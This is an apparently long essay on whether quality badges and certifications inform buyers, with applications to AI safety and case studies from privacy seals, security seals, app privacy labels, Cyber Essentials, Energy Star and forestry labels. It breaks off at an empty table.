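The quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times its quality to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them must sell at the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 are willing to sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, who therefore refuses to pay 1. If the price falls, the best of the remaining cars leave the market and the problem repeats, so no car is sold at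 any price.

Real markets seldom collapse so completely, and the market for AI has not. But qualities that buyers cannot see, such as safety, are still at risk. A developer that spends heavily on safety has to recover the cost from customers who may not be able to tell its product from a careless competitor's. Akerlof counted the honest business lost in this way as part of the cost of dishonesty, and he listed guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies.

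Sellers may also invest in safety without a badge if their own failures cost them money. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Accidents cost the agencies money, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little because its fees do not capture the full benefit. The model covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes, and it assumes that accidents hurt the firms that deploy the AI. That assumption fails for a hiring tool that wrongly rejects people who never find out why, so the lemons problem remains there.

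### When cheating does not pay

A badge can solve the lemons problem only if it is less attractive to sellers of bad products than to sellers of good ones. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out this condition for job applicants who use education to signal their ability. In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2. Each unit of education costs less able workers 1 and more able workers 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a required level of education and 1 to everyone else.

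If the required level of education is above 1, less able workers do not get it, because it would cost them more than the extra pay. If the level is below 2, abler workers still find it worthwhile. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in the example. A requirement of 1.9 identifies the same people as one of 1.1 but costs them more, so making a badge more burdensome does not necessarily make it more informative.

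Spence also pointed out that a signal can work for some kinds of ability and not others. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, is probably cheaper for a company that already keeps good records. The certificate may therefore separate organised companies from disorganised ones, but this helps a buyer judge safety only to the extent that organised companies make safer products.

A badge usually has the same price for safe and unsafe sellers of the same size, so the difference in cost has to come mainly from the risk of getting caught. Let *c* be the fee, *v* the extra income that the badge brings, *q* the probability that an unsafe seller is caught, and *F* the penalty, including lost customers. An unsafe seller stays away only if

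*v* < *c* + *qF*

Suppose the fee is 10, the extra income 100 and the penalty 500. If the scheme catches 5% of unsafe sellers, the badge costs them 10 + 25 = 35 on average, so they expect to make 65 and apply. If it catches 25%, the cost rises to 10 + 125 = 135 and they don't apply, since they break even at 18%.

Safe sellers must also find the badge worth buying. If the scheme never penalises them by mistake, they earn 100 for a fee of 10. If it wrongly penalises 20% of them, their average cost rises to 110 and they won't buy it either. A strict scheme therefore fails if it cannot distinguish safe products from unsafe ones. A high fee cannot replace detection, because if nobody is caught, a fee high enough to deter unsafe sellers also deters safe ones.

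The extra income from a badge may differ between sellers, which can produce adverse selection. A well-known company with a good reputation might gain only 5 and decide not to pay 10 for the badge. An unknown company with an unsafe product might gain 100 and apply, as long as the risk of detection is low. Elfenbein and colleagues found that eBay's badge was worth more to sellers with shorter records. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of theory and evidence from many markets, Dranove and Jin (2010) suggest that reputation may explain why certified sellers are not always better than uncertified ones, as with websites that carry the TRUSTe seal.

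A scheme can also weaken as buyers learn to trust the badge, because that trust makes the badge more profitable for unsafe sellers. If the extra income doubles to 200, catching 25% of unsafe sellers is no longer enough to deter them. The scheme would have to catch more than 38% or impose a larger penalty.

Repeated testing is one way to catch more unsafe sellers. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models audits of whether AI companies remove people's data from trained models on request. Each test can miss a violation, so the auditor runs several and treats failing any one of them as proof of non-compliance. In the badge example, four independent tests that each caught 5% of unsafe sellers would together catch about 19%, just enough to deter them. Extra tests also produce more false alarms, which limits how many the scheme can use.

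Lin and colleagues find that audits are more cost-effective when the auditor discloses how intensively it will inspect, because companies respond to a commitment they can see. A badge scheme could deter unsafe applicants by publishing how often and how thoroughly it tests. However, the auditor in their model is a regulator that can fine companies, not a certifier that needs their business. If a self-issued badge has no testing and no stated terms for withdrawal, *q* may be close to zero, so even a very large penalty would have little effect.

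### What silence means

Buyers can also draw conclusions when a seller has no badge. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and the economist Paul Milgrom both argued in 1981 that these conclusions alone could lead sellers to reveal their quality voluntarily.

Suppose five vendors have products worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to buyers, and each can prove its figure at no cost. If nobody discloses anything, buyers pay the average, 60. The best vendor can charge more by proving its product is worth 100. The other four are worth 50 on average, so the vendor at 80 discloses too, and then those at 60 and 40 do the same. The last vendor gains nothing by disclosing, but buyers can work out its quality from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, governments would not need to make disclosure compulsory.

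The argument needs strong assumptions, and the easiest to doubt is that disclosure is free. If proof costs 15, the top three vendors still disclose, but the vendor at 40 stays silent because disclosure would raise its price by only 10, from the silent vendors' average of 30. Buyers then cannot distinguish it from the worst vendor. The more an audit costs, the more respectable products end up in the silent group.

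Dranove and Jin list seven other assumptions. Quality must vary along a single, well-defined scale, and sellers must know their own quality completely and not withhold information for strategic reasons, such as avoiding a price war. Buyers must have the same preferences, be willing to pay for any improvement, know the range of quality on the market and have realistic expectations of sellers that disclose nothing. Several of these assumptions don't hold for AI safety. A model can be good at protecting data and bad at refusing dangerous requests, and its developer may not know how often it fails. Some buyers may not notice that a vendor has published nothing.

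Silence is particularly hard to interpret when the seller chooses the test. *Test Design* gives the example of a student who submits a paper to a journal and can hide a rejection. An employer who hears nothing does not know whether the journal rejected the paper, has yet to reply or never received it. Similarly, an AI developer with no published safety results may have run no tests or disliked the results. Developers can also choose an easy test, which is likely to produce a publishable result but may not reveal much. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that a missing certificate is a bad sign when sellers pay for certification, but reveals nothing about quality when buyers pay for it.

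Evidence from other markets suggests that unravelling, in which buyers' suspicion of silence pushes every seller to disclose, is often incomplete. Before the United States required nutrition labels, many producers of fattier salad dressings did not disclose the fat content, although measuring it was cheap. These unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat, and sales of the fattiest fell significantly once labels became mandatory. If buyers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings, the labels should not have reduced those sales.

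Dranove and Jin also describe American health insurers, only about half of which voluntarily reported their quality through an accreditation body. Those that let the body publish their results were better on average than those that did not, so publication was a favourable sign. However, some insurers that withheld their results were better than some that published them.

### Why a certifier might reveal very little

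The most informative badge may not be the most profitable one for the certifier. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) analyses a monopoly certifier that can find out sellers' quality and choose how much to reveal. Under certain conditions, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still capture much of the gain from trade.

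*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) describes a simple version in which the certifier reveals nothing. Suppose product values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and products sell for the average of 50 when buyers can't tell them apart. A certifier offers a badge for slightly less than 50 without examining the products. If buyers assume that any product without the badge is worthless, nearly every seller pays for one. Buyers know that nearly every product has the badge, so they still pay about 50, and most of that goes to the certifier. Safe and unsafe products carry the badge at almost the same rate, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

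The scheme works only because buyers are suspicious of sellers without the badge. If buyers treated an unbadged product as average, no seller would pay for an uninformative badge. A company's willingness to buy a badge is therefore weak evidence that the badge is informative, because the company may just be afraid of being the only one without it.

Many real certifiers reveal little more than a pass. According to *Coarse Grades*, organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories, which award pass/fail labels to participating firms, typically keep exact test results confidential. Lizzeri's result may explain this, but a pass is also easier for shoppers to understand than a page of measurements.

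Changing how certifiers charge may not make them more open. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators proposed that credit-rating agencies charge flat fees, so that they would not earn more by giving better ratings. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, show that flat fees can lead a certifier to reveal less. Suppose half of all products are worth 80 and half 20, and buyers assume that an uncertified product is worth 20. A certifier that can vary its fee may reveal the truth about every product, charge good sellers 60 and bad ones nothing, and earn 30 per seller on average. If it must charge everyone 30, bad sellers will not pay for a badge that shows their products are worth only 20. The certifier can earn the same profit only by giving both groups the same badge, so that all products sell for 50. Pollrich and Strausz leave misconduct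 by certifiers out of their model, so flat fees may still be worthwhile as protection against bought ratings.

Celik and Strausz's main result changes Lizzeri's conclusion for sellers who do not fully know the quality of their own products, as is often the case with AI. They distinguish what the seller already believes from what a new test would discover. A certifier without competitors reveals all of the seller's private information by offering several certificates at different prices and letting everyone see which one the seller chooses. But it performs too few new tests, even if testing costs it nothing, because sellers who are confident in their products gain most from accurate tests. If the certifier offers accurate tests to less confident sellers, the confident ones will be tempted by the cheaper option, and the certifier has to leave them more of the profit to keep them from choosing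 it.

In one of Celik and Strausz's examples, the certifier performs no informative tests, and buyers learn about quality only from how much each seller paid. That would be a serious flaw in AI safety, where a developer may wrongly believe that its model is safe and a buyer needs somebody to look for the faults the developer missed. Their economic model also requires buyers to see exactly which certificate a seller chose from the menu, but AI badges seldom give that much information.

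Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, find that under the scheme most profitable for the certifier, only some sellers learn their quality and buyers see only some of the results. A regulator who wanted to maximize transparency would choose a less precise test that gave the market more information overall.

Competition between certifiers could help, and Lizzeri shows that it can even lead to full disclosure. The evidence in Dranove and Jin's review is mixed. When two new firms began grading sports cards, they used finer grades than the established firm. But when the rating agency Fitch won a larger share of the corporate bond market, ratings became less informative and more favourable to bond issuers.

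The difference may be because sports card prices reflected each firm's grading standards, so a strict firm's grade was worth having. Where buyers do not distinguish between certifiers, a seller may as well choose the most lenient. AI vendors' badges often omit the certifier's name, which makes vendors more likely to choose a lenient one.

### Whether badges make products better

The calculations so far treat the share of safe products as fixed, but a badge could also encourage sellers to improve. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that companies improve their practices because audits and certificates are usually public. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, support part of this argument with a model in which a certifier raises quality, though by less than if buyers knew everything.

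The best example in Dranove and Jin's review is the restaurant hygiene grade cards that Los Angeles County introduced in 1998. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by 20%, mostly because hygiene improved in restaurants and home kitchens rather than because diners moved to cleaner restaurants. But restaurants had to take part, and the grades covered the hygiene that diners cared about. Most AI badges are voluntary, and many cover management procedures rather than the product's behaviour.

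When the US government began to publish some of the quality measures it collected on nursing homes, the published measures did not improve significantly and the unpublished ones got worse. Sellers of AI products could likewise respond to a badge that covers data security but not accuracy by moving staff from accuracy to security. Dranove and Jin reviewed the evidence from healthcare, education and finance in 2010 and could not say with confidence that disclosure had clearly helped consumers.

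Badges can also hurt good sellers without them. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that costly or very imperfect certification can leave a market worse off overall, because it lowers the average quality of uncertified goods and can push some good producers out. In the first row of the table, 60 safe products have no badge, perhaps because their makers are small firms that cannot afford the audit. Buyers who see no badge give each of these products a 14% chance of being safe, compared with 60% if there were no badge scheme.

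## Online security and privacy seals tested against the sites that carry them

Measuring how informative a badge is requires finding out which products are good without relying on the badge. This is easier for websites than for AI products, because researchers can visit thousands of sites and record what happens. Several studies have tested seals this way, and the results depend a good deal on how closely the issuer checks a site before and after awarding the seal.

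### TRUSTe and BBBOnline

TRUSTe was the best-known privacy seal on American websites in the 2000s. The company behind it is now called TrustArc and sells a responsible-AI seal. To carry the TRUSTe seal, a site paid up to $7,999 a year, assessed its own practices, disclosed how it collected and used personal information, and agreed to take part in a complaints process. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it.

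Edelman took his measure of safety from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware. Edelman matched SiteAdvisor's ratings with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnline, across more than 500,000 of the web's most popular sites.

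| Group of sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnline privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnline privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, which is a case of adverse selection. Most certified sites were still harmless, but a shopper who knew these figures would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

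The gap remained after Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simple sites can, so he also compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The association was weaker among these sites but still statistically significant.

BBBOnline belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of local organisations that handle complaints about companies. An applicant had to join its local bureau, have a satisfactory record of dealing with complaints and meet about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. The seal's likelihood ratio, calculated from the table, is about 2.4. That estimate is shaky because it depends on only three bad sites, and the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. With four more bad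 sites, the certified group would have had the same proportion of bad sites as the rest.

TRUSTe and BBBOnline both charged the sites they certified, and their top fees were similar, so fees alone do not explain why TRUSTe did worse. People in the industry attributed BBBOnline's better result to its detailed evaluation of applicants, but that evaluation was slow. BBBOnline reported only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the programme to new applicants. The Bureau gave less scrutiny to each of the about 50,000 members of its separate "reliability" seal, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the holders of the privacy seal.

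TRUSTe's membership also seems to have got worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable founding members gave the seal a good name, which dubious sites could then exploit while shoppers were slow to notice. He had no ratings from the earlier years, so the trend depends on his assumption that each site's conduct stayed the same.

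### TRUSTe's reply and the skipped reviews

Edelman first published his results in 2006, and TRUSTe (2006) rejected them. It said that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website before certification. It also objected to the use of SiteAdvisor as a benchmark, arguing that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, while a certification programme like its own would err towards trusting them.

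SiteAdvisor's errors could explain Edelman's result only if they fell more heavily on certified sites. A better objection is that TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor applied different criteria. TRUSTe's website rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it to offer intrusive advertising software, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. This is a better defence of TRUSTe's assessors than of the seal, because few shoppers would have known how narrow the rules were.

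TRUSTe and Edelman also argued about four certified sites he had named. TRUSTe answered that two had left the programme, that it had listed one by mistake, and that it would require the fourth to submit its software for a separate certification. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed sites had held its certificate for at least 13 months and the other for at least eight. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, but TRUSTe did not dispute that it had certified the two departed sites.

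Enforcement after certification also looked weak. By Edelman's count, TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. He cites a report that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. In its defence, TRUSTe pointed to its public expulsion of Gratis Internet, which New York's attorney general later sued. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had investigated the company after complaints in 2004 and cleared it.

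In a 2014 case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013 while its website told the public that it recertified every company each year. The FTC also charged that TRUSTe failed to make clients stop describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent how or when it certifies companies. The FTC (2015) made the settlement final the following March.

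TRUSTe said that the skipped reviews were less than 10% of those scheduled and concerned clients with multi-year contracts. According to a press report reproduced in PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), its chief executive added that 90% of those clients had two-year contracts, so TRUSTe reviewed them every other year. The seal looked the same on every site, so visitors could not tell which sites had missed a review, though a missed review does not mean that a site misbehaved.

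### Security seals and the flaws they missed

A security seal's claim is easier to test. The issuer, usually a security company, scans a client's website for weaknesses daily or weekly and supplies a logo for the site to display. Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues studied ten of these issuers in *Clubbing Seals* (2014) and found 8,302 websites that used their seals, more than a third of them shops. Seals cost between $84 and $2,388 a year, with no apparent relation between price and popularity. The two most popular came from the antivirus brands Norton and McAfee.

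To test whether sites with seals followed better security practices, Van Goethem and colleagues first matched 2,238 of them with unsealed sites in the same category and within ten places in a popularity ranking. They looked for nine outward signs of good or bad practice, such as a setting that keeps scripts from reading a visitor's cookies. Six showed no significant difference. Sealed sites did better on the cookie setting, which 42% used, compared with 30% of unsealed sites, and worse on two other protections. These signs are indirect, since a site can lack a protection and still be secure. But if seals mainly attracted careful owners, or made owners more careful, sealed sites should have done better on more of the signs.

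For a more direct test, the researchers asked 1,000 sealed sites for permission to look for weaknesses by hand, and nine agreed. Allowing one working day per site, they found serious flaws in seven. Six of the nine had flaws that were easy to find but that the seal provider had missed. In three of the four shops they examined, the researchers could order goods at a price they chose. Nine volunteers are a small and perhaps unusual sample. The result shows that a site could carry a seal despite serious flaws, but not whether sealed sites were more or less secure than average, because the researchers did not test any unsealed sites by hand.

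In the third experiment, Van Goethem and colleagues tested the providers themselves. They built a web shop with twelve known flaws and signed it up with eight of the ten providers; the other two required evidence of a genuine business. Only eleven of the flaws counted for providers that did not offer to look for malicious software. The best provider found five of eleven, five others found three or four, and two found none. Those two used tools that check a server's open connections and look for certain files, which cannot reveal most flaws in a shop's own software.

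Buying several seals would not have solved the problem, because four of the twelve flaws were missed by all eight providers. Three general-purpose scanners, which security professionals use and which issue no seal, did better, finding five, five and six of the eleven flaws that applied to them. Van Goethem and colleagues suggest that seal providers may tune their scanners to avoid false alarms, since a client who pays for a logo will not tolerate losing it by mistake. A professional tester can check a doubtful warning and discard it if it is false, but a provider that does not want to pay people to do this has a reason to scan less thoroughly.

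### Why a disappearing seal hides bad news

When a scan found a flaw, most of the providers gave the client a few days at most to fix it. If the client did not, the provider replaced the seal with an invisible image. This stops an insecure site from displaying a current seal, but visitors just see a page without one, as they would on the many sites that never bought a seal.

About 6,100 of the sealed sites were among the million most popular websites. If one in ten of these failed a scan and lost its logo, about 610 failed sites would be hidden among more than 990,000 that had never applied for a seal. Only one in about 1,600 sites without a seal would be a known failure, so a missing seal would give a visitor no good reason to be suspicious. People about to enter their card details would not know which sites had failed, although the provider would.

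A visible notice of failure would be more useful to visitors, but fewer sites would pay for a service that might put a warning on their own pages. The Norton logo stayed up whether or not the scan had found flaws. Two other providers also left their logos in place and changed only a status page, which visitors had to click through to see.

### A seal for sites that failed

ControlScan, an American company, offered seals even to sites that failed its security scan, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010). A site that passed could display "Verified Secure". A site that failed because the scan found an actual or potential severe weakness could display "Registered Member" for as long as it liked. That seal came with a statement that the site was working towards the payment-card industry's security standards, but ControlScan did not check whether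 it was.

The privacy seals worked much the same way. A site could get "Privacy Protected" by posting a privacy policy, without any review of what it did with people's data. A site that had not posted a policy could get "Privacy Reviewed", and both seals showed a shield. If good and bad applicants can both get a shield, and shoppers do not know how the two phrases differ, the shield's likelihood ratio is close to 1 among applicants.

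Each seal also displayed the current date, usually beside the word "verified", but ControlScan scanned sites weekly at most and did no further review for three of its seals. The date was probably more misleading than no date would have been, because visitors could reasonably take it as the date of the last check.

ControlScan settled with the FTC, which required it to have the seals taken down and suspended a $750,000 judgment because the company could not pay. The founder gave up $102,000 under a separate settlement. ControlScan had offered the seals since about October 2005, so shoppers had been relying on them for more than four years.

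### Apple's privacy labels

Apple's app privacy labels, launched in December 2020, are self-declarations in a standard format. Each developer states which of 32 kinds of data its app collects and for which of six purposes, and the app store displays the answers before a user downloads the app. Apple states that it has not verified the answers. Because the labels are more specific than most seals, outsiders could check them.

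In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) ran apps automatically on iPhones for three minutes each, recorded the data that left the phone, and compared it with each app's privacy label. Of the 5,102 apps they tested fully, 3,423 (67%) had a label that did not match the app's behaviour. In 3,281 apps, the label left out data that the app collected. Others gave the wrong purpose. For example, 347 developers said they collected data to make the app work when the data was used for advertising.

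In a check against human testers, about 89% of the mismatches the software reported were genuine, but it found only about 61% of those that existed. Many apps require a login, which the software could not complete, so the study probably missed inaccurate labels among the apps it ran. Xiao and colleagues concentrated on apps whose code could reach sensitive data or whose label contradicted their privacy policy, so the 67% is not an estimate for the whole store.

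Many of the developers were probably mistaken rather than dishonest. Apps usually contain code from other companies, for instance to show advertisements or count users, and Apple holds the developer responsible for declaring what that code collects. Xiao and colleagues examined the label instructions that 18 suppliers of such code gave to developers, and found 14 of them incomplete, wrong or vague. In other cases, the business that owned the app had not built it. One app-building service had produced 15 apps with inaccurate labels, all of which declared that they collected no data. An AI vendor that builds on another company's model can make the same kind of honest mistake, because it has to describe a system it did not build and cannot fully inspect.

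Google's equivalent labels for Android apps, introduced in 2022, have similar problems. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of nearly 5,000 apps in which 81% misrepresented their data practices. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) mentions another study in which developers declared too much as well as too little, which again suggests confusion more than deceit.

An inaccurate label can still carry some information. Apps that declare no data collection may well collect less on average than apps that admit to a lot, but these studies measured whether labels were correct and did not compare the two groups. Even so, a user who takes "Data Not Collected" literally will often be wrong, and only a researcher with special equipment is likely to notice.

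### Cyber Essentials, a basic scheme that may work

The strongest figures in favour of a simple badge come from Cyber Essentials, a security certificate that the UK government launched in 2014. It covers five basic precautions: firewalls, secure settings, user account controls, malware protection, and prompt security updates. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the government, describes two levels. For the basic level, a company answers an online questionnaire, a board member approves the answers, and an outside body reviews them and the supporting documents. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems. Both certificates last one year.

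*A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), by Anne W, an official at the National Cyber Security Centre, reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on cyber insurance than uncertified ones. In an earlier comparison, using claims from 2022 and organisations with the same insurance policy, the reduction was 80%. If certified organisations are a small minority of those insured, the 92% figure implies a likelihood ratio of about 12, where "good" means making no claim, which is far better than the ratio for any of the website seals. A UK government minister cited the 92% figure in October 2024 as proof that the scheme improves security.

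The figure does not prove that, because the organisations that apply for a certificate may have been safer to begin with. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held one in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Pye Tait Consulting found that certified organisations thought it highly likely they would have adopted the precautions anyway. Pye Tait noted that these organisations "may be more predisposed to being cyber secure", though overconfidence could also explain their answers.

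Selection alone could produce a large difference in claims. Suppose, for illustration, that the certificate has no effect, and that each year 2 in 1,000 careful firms make a claim, compared with 20 in 1,000 careless ones. If 90% of certified firms and 30% of uncertified firms are careful, the certified group will make 3.8 claims per 1,000 firms and the uncertified group 14.6. Certified firms would then make 74% fewer claims simply because more of them are careful. Selection would have to be more extreme to produce 92% by itself, so the precautions may well prevent some claims.

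The insurance could also distort the comparison, because the data come from the provider of a free policy that accompanies the certificate. Organisations without a certificate presumably chose to buy their cover, perhaps because they expected to need it, while some certificate holders may forget that they are insured and never claim. On the other hand, 35% of certified organisations in Pye Tait Consulting's survey first applied mainly because government contracts required it, so they did not necessarily care more about security than others. Firms that win government contracts may still be better organised in general.

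Other evidence supports the precautions more than the certificate. A laboratory study found that the precautions fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the relevant weaknesses in four imaginary company networks. According to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of research on security measures, the real figure is likely to be much lower because the study assumed that companies install updates promptly and chose weaknesses at random, while real attackers choose the ones that suit them. The review also found that prompt updating is among the best predictors of fewer incidents in real organisations, and that how well a company carries out a precaution, which is hard to judge from a questionnaire, matters more than whether it has adopted it. The 92% figure covers all certified organisations together, so it does not isolate the effect of the Plus level's hands-on tests.

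The cause of the difference hardly matters to a buyer choosing a supplier. If certified suppliers have fewer incidents, the certificate is useful even if it only identifies firms that were already careful. The cause matters much more to a government that wants to reduce attacks by persuading other firms to join. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the scheme issued a record 61,430 certificates in its latest annual figures, 20% more than a year earlier. In November 2026 the government began offering small and medium-sized firms a 75% discount (DCMS, *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands*, 2026). The new entrants should soon make fewer claims if the precautions themselves prevent most of them, but if selection explains most of the gap, cheaper certificates will attract less careful firms and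 the gap will shrink.

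## Ecolabels: rival labels, false applications and pass marks

Companies and other certifiers change their behaviour once a certificate becomes valuable. Environmental labels show this well because several have run for decades and governments collect data on the energy use and pollution the labels cover.

### Invented products in Energy Star

Energy Star, launched in 1992, is a US government label for energy-efficient products. By 2009 it covered more than 40,000 models, and the government was about to spend nearly $300 million on rebates for labelled appliances. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested whether a company could get the label by lying.

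GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators created four fake manufacturers made up of websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. They applied for the label for 20 nonexistent products, using invented figures that met the requirements. The programme certified 15, rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended.

One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system had checked the efficiency figures for unusual values, and officials thought it likely that nobody had read the product description. The website picture of a certified air cleaner showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Staff questioned a claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any certified competitor, but accepted an email from the fake manufacturer confirming the figure. Two of the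 fake firms received purchase requests from real companies because they were listed as Energy Star partners.

Only four of the 20 products needed outside confirmation. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after contacting the designated testing organisation and learning that it had never tested the fan. They also rejected a light bulb because no designated laboratory had certified it. The air cleaner needed a safety file number from Underwriters Laboratories, but staff again accepted an email instead. GAO received no answer about the fourth product, a string of lights with test results from an invented laboratory. Of the 16 products that needed no outside confirmation, the programme certified 14 and rejected none. The requirement for an outside test therefore helped only when somebody contacted the tester.

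At least 75% of GAO's false applications succeeded, so even if every honest application did too, an honest applicant was at most 1.33 times as likely as GAO to get the label. GAO did not measure any real products, and few manufacturers may lie as boldly as GAO did, so this does not mean that most labelled products were inefficient.

GAO also did not test the checks made after products went on sale. Officials said they tested some popular products each year and that manufacturers tested their competitors' products. Competitors' complaints had led to action over some LG refrigerators, and the Department of Energy later ordered LG to sell them without the label. Anyone can buy a refrigerator and measure its electricity use. A rival could test a chatbot's answers in much the same way, but not its developer's security controls or internal procedures.

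The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the label jointly with the Department of Energy, mostly relied on manufacturers' own figures. It had already planned to have laboratories test most types of products before certification, and it moved to third-party certification in 2010, after GAO's investigation. Manufacturers objected to the burden. According to *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022), the process later became a hybrid, in which some manufacturers need third-party certification and others can still submit a list of qualifying products.

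### Refrigerators at the pass mark

Houde, an economist, studied how manufacturers responded to the Energy Star label by comparing the electricity use of full-size refrigerators on the American market with the legal limit. To qualify, a refrigerator had to use 10% less electricity than the limit until 2004, 15% less until 2008 and 20% less after that. Most models just met either the legal limit or the Energy Star requirement.

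The second group shifted whenever the requirement changed. The EPA usually announced a change a year ahead, and manufacturers brought out models that met the new requirement within that year. Once the change took effect, they discontinued models that had lost the label. They offered few models that went well beyond the current requirement unless a stricter one was coming.

If the legal limit for a type of refrigerator is 500 kilowatt-hours a year, a pass mark 20% below it is 400. A model that uses 400 gets the same label as one that uses 325, and models that use 405 or 500 get no label. A manufacturer that reduces consumption from 405 to 400 can charge 1% to 6% more, by Houde's estimate. If it goes on to 325, it gains nothing from buyers who look only for the label. Houde mentions that manufacturers may also hold back improvements so that the regulator does not learn that a stricter requirement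 is feasible.

The pass mark also depends on a refrigerator's size and features, so a large model with the label can use more electricity than a small one without it. Houde relied on consumption figures that manufacturers reported, and some models at the threshold may have reached it through favourable measurement. GAO noted earlier findings that manufacturers could use a product's computer controls to manipulate energy tests.

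An AI badge with a pass mark would create a similar incentive. If it required a model to refuse 95% of dangerous requests in a test, a developer whose model reached 95% would have little commercial reason to improve it. The badge would not help buyers distinguish that model from one that refused 99.9%, even though the first would comply with 50 times as many dangerous requests in the test.

A graded label shows such differences, but buyers have to read it. American refrigerators already carry a second, compulsory label that estimates their running cost. Houde found that some buyers use this estimate and ignore Energy Star, while others rely on Energy Star and will pay much more for it than it saves them. Many ignore both. In an earlier paper, *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (2014), he estimated that imperfect information costs $12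 to $17 per refrigerator sold. A scale with a few levels may be a reasonable compromise. LEED, a certificate for green buildings, has four levels, from Certified to Platinum. This gives developers a reason to go beyond the lowest level, although buildings could still cluster just above each threshold.

A label is also less informative when its pass mark is so low that most products qualify. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2010) cites a newspaper report that 11% of light fixtures but 89% of televisions were eligible for Energy Star. If the most efficient models are the ones that qualify, a labelled light fixture is in the top 11% for efficiency, while a labelled television is only above the bottom 11%.

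Despite these flaws, there are signs that Energy Star worked. The share of refrigerators that only just met the legal limit tended to fall between changes in the requirement, as more models reached the label's threshold. The label may have encouraged better technology, or manufacturers may have copied their competitors. In a 2013 draft of the same study, Houde simulated the refrigerator market and concluded that the programme "performs surprisingly well" on economic efficiency. The published version describes the programme's economic effectiveness as ambiguous.

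### A strict label and an easier rival

In 1993, environmental groups including Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund set up the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) to certify well-managed forests. A year later, the American forest industry created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave companies more flexibility. In 2005, FSC supporters bought a full-page newspaper advertisement comparing the industry's label to a fox guarding a henhouse.

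An easier label may help the environment by attracting companies that would never meet the strict one. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) uses an economic model to work out when the environmental gain exceeds the loss. In the model, buyers pay more for greener products, but each further improvement adds less to the price. Firms differ in how much an improvement costs them, and each chooses the most profitable label for it, or no label. A non-governmental organisation (NGO) sets its standard to maximise total improvement, while an industry association sets its standard to maximise the industry's profits.

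The NGO's standard is stricter under fairly general conditions. The table shows an example in which firms' costs are spread evenly over a range. The last column shows each standard multiplied by the share of firms that meet it. The units are arbitrary.

| Labels available | NGO standard | Firms with NGO label | Industry standard | Firms with industry label | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
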